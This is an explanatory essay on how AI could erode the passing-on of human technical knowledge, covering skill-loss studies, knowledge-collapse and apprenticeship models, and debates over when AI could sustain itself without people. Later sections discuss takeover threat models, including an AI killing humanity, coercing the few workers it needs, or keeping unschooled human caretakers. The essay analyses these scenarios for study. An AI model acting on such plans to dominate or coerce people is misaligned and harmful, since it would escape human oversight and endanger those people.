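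Some technical skills might survive in the same way, as hobbies or competitions, even if machines did all the paid work. Asimov's technician rediscovered arithmetic as a hobby. This is much easier with skills that people can practise cheaply and safely, such as chess, than with skills like treating a town's drinking water, which amateurs can't be allowed to experiment with. Amateurs might keep up mathematics and programming for centuries, even when nobody was left who had run a large power station.

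### From single tasks to a whole society

All the studies of people at work or in class measure averages, but a town loses control of its water only when nobody is left who can run the plant. A town with twenty operators would still be fairly safe if they all became a little worse. If eighteen lost the skill completely, the average would fall sharply, but the other two could still teach people. It is hard to tell from the average which of these is happening. People may also gain other skills when a machine takes over part of their work, and the experiments mostly don't measure those.

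Most of these studies also cover short periods. The programmers worked for about an hour, the pupils had four sessions, and the Polish doctors' results cover six months. The Norwegian trial took about three and a half years, but AI was in use for only part of that time. The pilots had spent most of their careers with automation, but nobody had tested them at the start. None of the studies shows whether an effect grows over decades, or what happens when people who learned less become the teachers.

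Larger data sets don't yet show whether AI is eroding learning across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper does not claim that such erosion is already happening. To find out, researchers would have to follow apprentices for years and regularly test them without the machine.

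The machines in these experiments also did less than newer ones can. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant that responded only when asked, and they expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do a whole task. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since someone who hands over a whole task may not have to think about what to ask.

Bainbridge worried about operators who lose their skill and then have to rescue a failing process. That risk gives a water plant's owner a reason to keep operators in practice, but the reason would disappear if the machine became so reliable that nobody ever had to rescue it. The town's water might be safer than ever, but the town would have no skilled operators to turn to when the owner raised the price.

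## How knowledge can stop being passed on without a ban

A town can replace an operator who loses her skill as long as someone else is learning the job. A society loses technical knowledge only when the next generation fails to learn it, which can happen without anyone wanting it. Young people may decide that the work is no longer worth learning, firms may need fewer apprentices, and governments may see less reason to pay for schools. Economists have built mathematical models of the choices that learners and firms make, and AI researchers have made a related, non-mathematical argument about states and culture. Their conclusions depend on assumptions, and nobody has yet measured whether those assumptions hold.

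### Learners and the shared stock of knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has yet to go through peer review, divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is useful to everyone in a field, while context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation. A doctor has to know how diseases work and also what is wrong with this patient. At the waterworks, general knowledge covers how clay and coagulants behave, and context-specific knowledge covers what came down the river last night. (Either kind can be codified or tacit.)

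In the model, the effort people put into solving their own problems also adds to shared knowledge. An operator who works out the right dose after a storm solves her own problem, and she also learns something about storms that she may mention to a colleague or write up for a trade journal. Her addition to shared knowledge is tiny and mostly helps other people, so it gives her no reason to try harder. Economists call an effect on others that the person causing it ignores an externality.

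Now an AI system starts to advise her on the dose. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the system gives accurate context-specific advice but contributes no general knowledge. The advice does part of what her effort used to do, so she makes less effort. This is sensible, because she gets a good dose for less work. But she also adds less to the shared stock of knowledge, and so does every other operator with the same system.

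The stock needs topping up because the world keeps changing. New diseases appear, and rivers pick up new pollutants. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock, X, by how precisely shared knowledge matches the current state of the world (one divided by the variance of the error). Each generation passes it on to the next according to this equation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here E is the community's total learning effort, λ is how much a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations.

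In an invented example, Σ² is 0.1, and a generation inherits a stock of 5 and adds another 5 by its own effort. The total is 10, so the next generation inherits 1/(1/10 + 0.1), which is also 5. If AI advice halves what each generation adds, the inherited stock settles at about 3.9. If people stop learning altogether, it falls from 5 to 3.3, then to 2.5, then to 2, and continues towards zero.

The stock of general knowledge might fall below 3.9, because people's effort also depends on its size. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand. So when the stock shrinks, people gain less from studying their own situations and make less effort, which shrinks the stock further. It may settle at a lower level or fall to zero, which is knowledge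 collapse.

Which of these happens depends on how elastic effort is, meaning how sharply people reduce their effort when learning benefits them less. In the model, effort e reduces a person's utility by e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. The elasticity is 1/(α − 1), and its critical value is 4.

The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a very small stock, X, with the effort people choose to make. By the equation above, the effort needed is proportional to X². The payoff from a little extra effort is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed, and the stock dies out. If the elasticity is below 4, people do more than enough to maintain a small stock, and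 it grows back.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Stock of general knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Above zero, but lower the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High if it starts high enough, otherwise zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, wherever it starts |

When effort is elastic, a small improvement in AI could therefore do great damage. As the AI's advice gets better, the high-knowledge outcome gets somewhat worse until the advice reaches the threshold, where that outcome ceases to exist. When effort is less elastic, there is no such threshold, but people still end up knowing less than they would have without the AI, and the stock of knowledge approaches zero if the advice gets more and more accurate without limit.

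### Making the advice worse on purpose

In the model, more accurate AI advice at first makes people better off because they make better decisions. Beyond some point, the loss of general knowledge outweighs this benefit, and further accuracy does harm. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random noise to the advice. If the stock of general knowledge is in danger, the regulator first imposes a complete moratorium on the advice, so that people have to learn for themselves, and then permanently caps its accuracy at the best level. The moratorium works only if enough knowledge remains for the stock to recover. According to MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), both phases are necessary in general, but in the paper a society that still knows enough can skip the moratorium.

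The regulator would have little room for error. In very large communities, the ratio of the best level of accuracy to the level that causes total collapse approaches 1/α. Since collapse is a trap only when α is below 1.25, the best level must be more than 80% of the disastrous one. A regulator who set the cap 25% above the best level would exceed the disastrous level, and no one currently knows how to measure where that level is.

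The rule would also be hard to defend to the people living under it. A hospital would have to give today's patients worse advice than it could so that doctors would still understand medicine decades later. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) regards this remedy as politically infeasible and favours pooling knowledge more effectively instead. The model partly supports this view, since better pooling always makes people better off and raises the accuracy that a society can tolerate. But this threshold rises slowly. In very large communities, each doubling in the number of people who share knowledge raises it by only the same fixed amount.

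AI might also help people pool knowledge, as search engines have. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model and find that the stock of shared knowledge still shrinks unless pooling improves quickly enough as AI advice gets better.

### Whether people would stop learning

The model doesn't prove that AI must destroy human knowledge, because the paper doesn't estimate the elasticity on which that result depends. Kallel and El Louadi complain that popular accounts presented it as a Nobel laureate's proof. Experiments in which programmers and pupils learned less with an AI assistant show that people do cut back on effort, but not how much effort responds to a given change in its payoff. Kallel and El Louadi want researchers to measure the elasticity in the field, but they define it as the response of effort to AI accuracy. A figure measured that way couldn't be compared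 directly with the critical value of 4, which concerns the response of effort to its payoff.

An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the payoff from extra effort fell by 10%. It also means that someone who doubled her hours of study would find the next hour only 19% more burdensome, which is hard to believe. Professional standards, curiosity and obligation would keep effort up. The MIT Stone Center describes learning as "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, where AI would erode general knowledge without eliminating it.

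The rewards of a trade may affect whether people enter it more than how hard they study for it. A school-leaver who is torn between waterworks and nursing needs only a slight push to choose nursing, and then she learns nothing about waterworks. If many school-leavers are in her position, a small fall in the rewards of waterworks jobs could leave the training course with no students. The model does not include career choice, so this is only a guess at how its conditions might be met.

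People might also spend the effort they save on other work. Kallel and El Louadi note that if programmers who no longer fix routine bugs worked on harder problems and published what they found, the shared stock of knowledge could grow. They say this could refute the whole mechanism. Studies showing that AI makes workers faster don't settle the question, because they measure what workers produce for their employers, not what workers add to common knowledge.

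The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the model well, but the same drop would appear if programmers had moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge would still exist. However, programmers at other firms can't read those private chats, while the company running the chatbot may be able to train its next model on them. That would make people more dependent on the company even if no knowledge were lost.

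Another objection is that AI may generate general knowledge itself. In a second extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a constant flow of machine-made discoveries, which they call synthetic data, to X + λE in the equation. The stock then can't reach zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. They expect such discoveries mainly where a machine can check its own results, as in games, formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. In other fields, a machine that learns from its own unchecked output may only repeat its mistakes.

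The extension describes how much society knows, but who holds that knowledge determines how dependent people are on machines. Suppose an AI discovers a better coagulant and publishes the formula. The stock of knowledge in the equation rises, but if nobody studies the formula, no resident of the town can use it. The model also assumes that a person makes the final decision and needs general knowledge to understand the advice, but the plant's AI sets the dose itself. Residents would then have no practical reason to learn about water, and human knowledge of it would fade as it does in the example without effort. The water would stay as clean as ever, so no drop in quality would warn them.

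Finally, the people in the model are all alike, and each generation lives for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who matter most. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who reported that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Much of their work is helping and teaching the young. Such old experts pass on general knowledge as their main activity, and they don't stop because a machine gives good advice on today's problem. In the model's equation, they would add a constant amount to the stock of knowledge each generation, as synthetic data does, so the stock could not fall to zero.

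A few teachers would preserve a disproportionate share of the knowledge, because a small stock takes very little effort to maintain. In the numerical example, each generation initially added 5 to the stock. If everyone stopped learning except some elders who added 0.1, a fiftieth as much, the stock would settle at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its old level.

But the town's retired operator could teach only because she had set the dose every day for decades. If her successors only watched a screen, they would grow old with nothing to teach, and Robbins's constant would fall to zero one generation after everyone else's effort did. Robbins seems aware of this, since she wants institutions to create posts in medicine, law, engineering and education that require decades of judgement, but somebody would still have to give young people the chance to acquire that judgement.

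### Firms and their apprentices

Firms pass on most technical knowledge by hiring beginners. In Ide's model, generations overlap, and everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill. Each needs novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, and a novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices therefore compete to work with the best experts and will accept lower wages to do so.

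In a simple example, 100 experts are available to train 100 novices. If each expert who takes on novices trains four, the best 25 experts train all 100. Then a machine takes over half of the novices' tasks, so an expert needs only two novices. The best 50 experts now train the 100 novices. Employment figures would not change, because all the novices still have jobs, but the average rank of the experts training them falls from 13th to between 25th and 26th.

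The difference grows when the novices become mentors themselves. If each mentor trains four novices, then after two rounds of training everyone's skill traces back to the seven best of the original experts. If each trains two, it traces back to the best 25. The best methods still spread, but more slowly.

In Ide's model, automation of this sort raises output at once, because machines do the tasks better and the freed novices allow more experts to go into business. But growth is permanently slower afterwards, so output eventually falls below what it would have been without the machines. With Ide's illustrative numbers, output starts about 68% higher and is slightly lower three periods later. These numbers are not estimates, so the timing means little, but because the gains come before the losses, a government that judged the technology by its first results could be misled.

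Experts can stop passing on their knowledge without intending to. Training with a top expert is worth a great deal to a novice and to everyone she will later teach. But she has no savings, and she can't borrow against her future skill because a bank couldn't repossess it, so she can pay only with her labour. Once her wage has fallen to zero (or, in practice, to poor pay for very long hours), she has nothing more to offer. The expert compares her labour with the machine's and chooses the machine, ignoring much of the value of the training lost with the job. Ide shows that society can lose more from this automation than it gains, if it gives enough weight to future incomes.

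The model is limited as an account of how a society forgets, because in its main version nobody forgets anything. Each generation is more skilled than the last, though by less than it could have been. Some novices find no mentor, and so never become experts, only if experts need fewer than one novice each on average. The town's water plant has no experts left, so it is well beyond that point.

Automation can also let the best experts train more novices. Suppose machines halve the number of novices needed on a project but save the expert so much time that she can supervise three projects instead of one. She now trains six novices instead of four, and the best 17 experts are enough to train all 100 novices. Ide finds that this can happen when machines are much more productive than novices and supervising them instead frees a lot of the expert's time. It does not happen when machines are only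 slightly better than novices, or when the expert's attention goes mainly to the tasks people still do.

New technology also creates tasks for beginners. The electronic spreadsheet took over clerks' arithmetic, but it made calculation so cheap that firms wanted far more of it, and junior analysts were put to work cleaning data and checking formulas. Apprentices also lose nothing when a machine takes over a routine task that teaches them nothing, such as photocopying. And an expert may teach each apprentice better when she has two rather than four, which would partly make up for the fall in the average mentor's rank.

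Ide thinks the evidence so far suggests that generative AI is reducing the number of places with good mentors rather than increasing it. He cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms but kept their senior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline of 16% in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed, and a Danish study found little effect on earnings. None of these studies follows young people to their next job, so they can't show whether those people ended up with worse mentors, which is the point of the model. Ide has only press reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms.

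Better evidence that first jobs matter comes from outside AI. Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Worse mentors may be part of the reason, but lower-ranked institutions may also give their staff less time and money for research.

The model also assumes that only people can teach tacit skill. Ide notes that AI might eventually teach it too, by showing novices a wide range of examples and guiding them on demand. This would end the shortage of good mentors, because one system could teach a million novices. A town could then train as many water operators as it liked, if the owner of the teaching system allowed it.

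### States, schools and culture

In both models, a government could step in, but Kulveit and colleagues ask why it would want to. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people's work and cooperation may matter more, but is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

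Public education is one of their examples. States have needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight for them, and this gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Taxes work in the same direction. A treasury that lives on a share of people's wages gains when people learn to do more valuable work. If AI systems did most of the work, the treasury would live on a share of their profits instead, and another year of engineering school would bring it next to nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens. (How rulers have treated the education of people they didn't need is a matter for history, and the comparison alone doesn't settle it.)

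Technical knowledge can stop being passed on even when no minister is hostile to learning. A minister choosing between funding an engineering faculty and a hospital ward may see that the faculty's graduates can't find work and that fewer students apply each year. If she cuts the faculty, the shortage of graduates gives firms another reason to automate. The loss is drift rather than neglect because nobody in this case is dominant.

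Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Until now, ideas and practices such as recipes and craftsmanship could spread only through people, so those that helped people tended to last. A community that clung to very harmful practices usually lost out to others, and the same would presumably go for one that forgot something vital, such as how to dig wells. When a machine supplies the water, a village that has forgotten how to dig wells is no worse off than one that remembers. Parents then have less reason to pass the knowledge on, and children have less reason to admire those who have it.

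Lessons need not get worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to offer personal mentoring and teaching on a scale that human teachers can't match. They compare one possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Technical education could follow a similar pattern. Children might understand chemistry better than their grandparents did without any of them being allowed near a dosing pump or having a reason to ask for access.

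Voters could go on paying for schools. Parents send their children to school partly to be looked after, to make friends and to grow up as decent citizens, and none of this depends on the labour market. If AI made a country much richer, schools would also take up a smaller share of its budget. And democratic governments already court people whose work they don't need, such as retired people, who rarely serve in armies and pay little tax on wages but do vote.

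Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes may also count for less. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and tell them what to do. A government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their service as soldiers and police would risk less by ignoring them. The case of retired people is consistent with this argument, since they live among workers who expect to retire one day. But the argument is a forecast about institutions that no one has observed, and the paper doesn't say how fast the need for people would have to shrink before elections lost their force. Voters who expected this to happen might use their power while they still had it.

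A bigger weakness of relying on voters is that they can keep every school open and the town can still lose the knowledge it needs. Schools teach basics such as reading and fractions, but running a waterworks takes a specialised course and then years of working beside someone who already does it. Parents would protest if the government closed the primary school, but hardly anyone would notice when the last course in water treatment failed to attract students. However, such a course is cheap, because the town needs only a dozen people to take it.

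The remedies for the other two failures also need a government that wants them. Ide suggests subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, public support for apprenticeships, and taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation. If the money came from taxing AI, Kulveit and colleagues would warn that people were escaping dependence on machines by depending more on the state. They also point out that states compete, and that a state which holds back its AI risks falling behind. That risk is a strong objection to capping the accuracy of AI advice across a whole economy, but a much weaker one to paying a dozen apprentices to learn a job that a machine already does. The apprenticeships would cost a rich country almost nothing and give its rivals no advantage.

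## What machines still need from people

The AI system that runs the town's water plant can choose the dose of coagulant, but it can't replace a worn pump. The local crew does that, and crews elsewhere maintain the servers the system runs on. A dominant party that relies on such people has a reason to keep them alive and able to work. Whether it also has a reason to educate them depends on what the work involves.

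*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) discusses AI that would not rely on anyone. Whether an AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter Cotra edits, an AI might be able to run a power station through robots but still need people because they have kept that job and the robots are not in place.

### From the power station to the mine

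An AI model needs electricity whenever it runs. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power stations and that many parts of the system can break and need replacing. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre also needs working pumps and fans, and people to clear filters and fix leaks. When a chip fails, a technician has to find the right rack, pull out the faulty part and put in a new one, which is fairly simple work.

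Making the new part is much harder. Somebody has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. AI Impacts notes that each step in the supply chain has only a few key firms, in different parts of the world. Engineers carry much of these firms' knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found it hard to copy.

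*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, also covers manual jobs. Lee, who writes about technology for the newsletter Understanding AI, mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Self-driving trucks still need someone to unload them.

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. The town has the same difficulty with its manual, but a chip factory has far more machines and far more knowledge that nobody wrote down.

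### If nobody replaced the chips

Suppose deliveries of new chips stopped, while power and cooling somehow continued. Suppose also that chips last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, so that an old chip is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. The share still working after t years is then:

Share still working = e^(−t/6)

After one year, 85% of the chips still work, falling to 37% after six years and 14% after twelve. Half have failed after a little over four years. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 46 new ones a day to keep that many working.

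Six years is the middle of AI Impacts' estimate, which is five to seven. It is a rough figure. Businesses often scrap working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so the age at which they replace chips may say little about how long the chips would run if no new ones came. The result changes a good deal if the average is wrong:

| Average lifetime of a chip | Still working after 6 years | Still working after 12 years |
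|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 2% |
| 6 years | 37% | 14% |
| 12 years | 61% | 37% |

The constant failure rate is also a simplification. If chips wore out like light bulbs, most would last for years and then fail around the same time.

AI systems could make up for some of the loss. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that they could distil themselves into smaller models or make their code more efficient, so more copies would fit on the same hardware. With chips that last six years, the number of copies would hold steady if, about every four years, better software halved the computing power each copy needed. But she expects such improvements to run out eventually. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because a grid with no repair crews would probably fail long before half the chips did.

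AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone, starting from something like today's society, would probably doom itself. A very capable AI might work out how to do all the jobs in the chain, but unless it had tried them, its survival would depend on untested skills. It could try them first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice one lying about its goals. It could also coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, but there are many of them, spread all over the world.

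This argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because it must survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might not have such goals, though it would then also have less reason to seize power by killing people. One reader commented that the essay overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never seriously tries to solve these problems from the AI's side. Kaveh (2026), however, complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that stories of extinction contain a lot of computer science and very little about how long it would take to haul enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation.

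Even if AI Impacts is right, an AI would only have to spare the people whose work it needed, and it could still dominate them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while depending on people for important physical tasks.

### How much output depends on people

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes a way to measure how much machines need people. For any sector of the economy, she asks how much output would fall if all the people stopped working, and how much if all the machines did.

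Farming would lose 100% of its output without people, because a combine harvester can't harvest anything without an operator. It would probably lose well over 90% without machines, since people would have to farm like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

To see when the losses would add up to 100%, suppose people and machines together produce 100 units, people alone would produce P, and machines alone would produce M.

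- Loss from removing people = 100 − M
- Loss from removing machines = 100 − P
- Sum of the losses = 200 − (P + M)

The losses add up to 100% only if P + M = 100, meaning people and machines produce no more together than they would separately. In farming, P is below 10 and M is zero. If people and machines could each do nearly the whole job alone, P + M would be well above 100 and the losses would add up to less than 100%.

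Cotra defines three thresholds and applies them to AI research and AI production. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. Her estimates for research date from April 2026.

| Threshold | Meaning | In symbols | Estimate for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something, however slowly | M is above 0 | Within a couple of years, and possibly already reached |
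| Parity | Removing the AI systems would do more harm than removing the people | M is above P | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if people were gone | M is above 100 | Within a year of parity |

Machines have reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by deferring to her own program on every move, but she adds nothing to its play, and supporting her costs money.

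Elicit's investor update, *What's going on in AI?* (2026), puts Cotra's date for parity in AI research at early 2030. At the end of her Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra argues that production would follow. AI systems developed through automated research could probably learn new skills, such as mining or operating robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three thresholds in production would then mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. Elicit guesses that the whole production chain might be automated by about 2032.

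Machines that could barely produce what they needed could still keep a small population of AI systems running. If they could make 20,000 chips a year by themselves, and chips lasted six years on average, the number in use would settle at 120,000. If people and machines together had kept millions of chips running, this would be a catastrophic decline, but some AI systems would continue to run.

Nobody is likely to notice when a sector reaches adequacy because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, offers newer evidence about research. It quotes Cotra's reaction to METR's investigation of Anthropic. She thought the company had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. This evidence concerns only research, and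 an AI company that does research twice as fast still needs people to repair its cooling pumps.

Cotra's measure also does not distinguish people by skill. A sector could lose all its output if its people were removed, even if none of them had any training. So a loss of 100% shows that machines need people, but not that they need people who understand the work.

### When machines could manage alone

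In their debate, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Ege Erdil's forecast is closer to Cotra's, though it concerns full automation rather than self-sufficiency. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median as 2040. He expects that by 2027 AI systems will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

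Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching working robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at a university and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits limited their spread. He expects that after someone builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair.

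Robots' hands are one obstacle. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they can't easily pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could use other sensors to make up for a poor sense of touch, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to supplement their cameras. Cotra suspects that the bigger problem is the AI controlling the robots, in which case better AI would make existing bodies much more useful.

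Repair may be a more serious obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot, especially if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. So he would see a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

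Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most of these robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. They then suppose that robots become far more useful and demand soars at the end of 2027. In that scenario, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main limits are the time it takes to build factories and the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

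These figures weaken one part of Lee's case. If a capable humanoid existed, industry could probably make tens of millions of them within ten or fifteen years, and sooner if robots helped build robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out. But they assume a capable robot exists rather than predicting that one will, and they don't estimate how often it would break down. Their figures are also for a fairly basic design, and a robot with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

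Cotra has two answers to Lee's worry about tacit knowledge in the fabs. The first is that companies will pay to train AI on what the Taiwanese experts do, because chips are scarce and automation would make new fabs easier to build. The second is that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating a fab's staff would bring large gains, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine work, but he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. He also thinks the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge may be the main thing holding back American fabs, in which case an AI that had learned it would be very valuable.

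This learning could be slow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. A fab would have to let the AI practise on expensive machines, presumably with skilled people nearby to catch its mistakes. Those people would have a good deal of bargaining power until the AI had learned what they knew.

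Cotra also sees a way for superintelligent systems to do without robots. They might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades. Their forecasts differ partly because nobody has good evidence about how fast such systems would work.

### Thousands or tens of millions of people

Long before AI is self-sufficient, it might need far fewer people than it does now. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She asked him whether, in a heavily automated future, millions of robots might need help from only a few thousand people. He didn't think so, and first suggested tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions.

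His reason is mostly geography. Robots may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person has to be at the mine for the other 1%. Suppose 30 million people now keep AI running and machines take over 99% of their work. The remaining work would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. But if many sites each need somebody for only half an hour a day and are too far apart to share a worker, far more than 300,000 people will have to be on call.

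The number also depends on how often robots break. In another invented example, ten million robots each need one repair a week, and a mechanic can do 25 repairs a week, so the robots need 400,000 mechanics. If each robot broke down only once a year, fewer than 8,000 mechanics would be enough.

Lee expects companies to keep using simple robots bolted to the floor, with a person bringing them parts, because this is cheaper than building a humanoid that can do everything. This is plausible while wages are low compared with the price of a humanoid. The argument is weaker for a dominant AI that wanted to stop depending on people, since it might pay extra for independence.

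The dispute matters because a few thousand people are much easier to control than tens of millions. Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough it can coerce or enough willing to defect. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to guard, and they could stop the machines by striking, even if none had much education. Nobody knows how many people AI needs today. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it shrinks.

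### Hands without schooling

Cotra also asked Lee about a society in which people with no special training keep an AI running. They wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Both discussed this society as a hypothetical, like the town's crew with their headsets.

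When a pump at the waterworks starts to rattle, the AI identifies a worn bearing from the sound. It tells a crew member which valve to close, which bolts to undo and how to seat the new part. She needs dexterity and some patience. Because the AI makes every diagnosis, she could do such jobs for twenty years without learning why bearings fail or what the pump is for. She would never get the practice that Bainbridge thought essential to understanding a process.

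Someone who has changed forty bearings might learn a good deal anyway. She will probably start to recognise the rattle, and she could ask the AI what causes it, but whoever controls the AI decides whether it answers.

The table shows how the distinction might apply to different jobs. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has tested how far instruction through an earpiece can replace training in this kind of work.

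| Job | Could a guided novice do it? | What would still take training |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed chip | Yes | Very little |
| Changing a pump or connecting a cable | Probably, after some practice | Safe handling of tools |
| Welding a high-pressure pipe | No | Long practice of hand and eye |
| Finding out why a machine in a fab spoils wafers | Only if the AI already knows the machine | Years of experience, until the AI has it |
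| Restarting the AI's own servers after a total power failure | Perhaps not, as the instructions might stop | Enough understanding to work alone |

Tacit knowledge protects people less than one might expect. An AI might learn to judge the clumps in the old operator's beaker by training on thousands of pictures paired with the results, without anyone stating a rule. It could then tell a novice what dose to add. Welding is different because even an AI that knew everything about it would need a practised person to do the work, at least until robots could.

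Emergencies are a better reason to keep people who understand the system. An earpiece is useless if the servers behind it have lost power, which is when the AI would most need help. This is why, in one scenario, an AI keeps a few human caretakers. However, an AI with copies in many places could keep giving instructions unless all the copies failed together, and a small model on a battery-powered device might be enough to talk someone through a restart. A dominant party might therefore train only a few hundred people for emergencies.

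Guided workers would also have little power as individuals, since anyone who can work with their hands and follow instructions through an earpiece could replace a worker who changes bearings. A welder would have more power, but her skill is narrow. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, most of whom wouldn't need highly advanced skills. They could train during the year or so it takes to build the factories.

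A dominant party that needs people for maintenance has a reason to teach them only the skills it can't replace with instructions, which may be a small part of technical knowledge. For example, it could train welders very well without teaching them how the plant works.

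## When those in power educate, neglect or restrict the people under them

The owner of the town's water plant needs people who can change a bearing by following instructions, and gains little by teaching them more. The owner could still pay for lessons, let people learn what they liked, or stop them from learning. Factory owners, landlords, slaveholders and governments have faced similar choices about the people who worked for them, and economists and historians have tried to explain the decisions these groups made.

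### Owners who gain from schooling and owners who lose

European factory owners came to support public schools because skilled workers made their machines more profitable, according to Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*. A standard production formula shows how:

Output = K^α × H^(1−α)

The profit on each unit of capital is α(H/K)^(1−α), where K is the stock of machines and buildings, H is the total skill of the workforce, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. If α is one third and owners double their capital while workers' skills stay the same, the profit on each unit falls by 37%. If skills also double, the profit on each unit stays the same.

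Each extra year of school adds less to a child's skill than the year before, so owners got more skill for the money by educating many children than by educating a few for longer. Poor families couldn't borrow to pay for school. A manufacturer could found his own school, but James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the 1860s that other people would get the benefit. Owners therefore wanted the state to educate the children.

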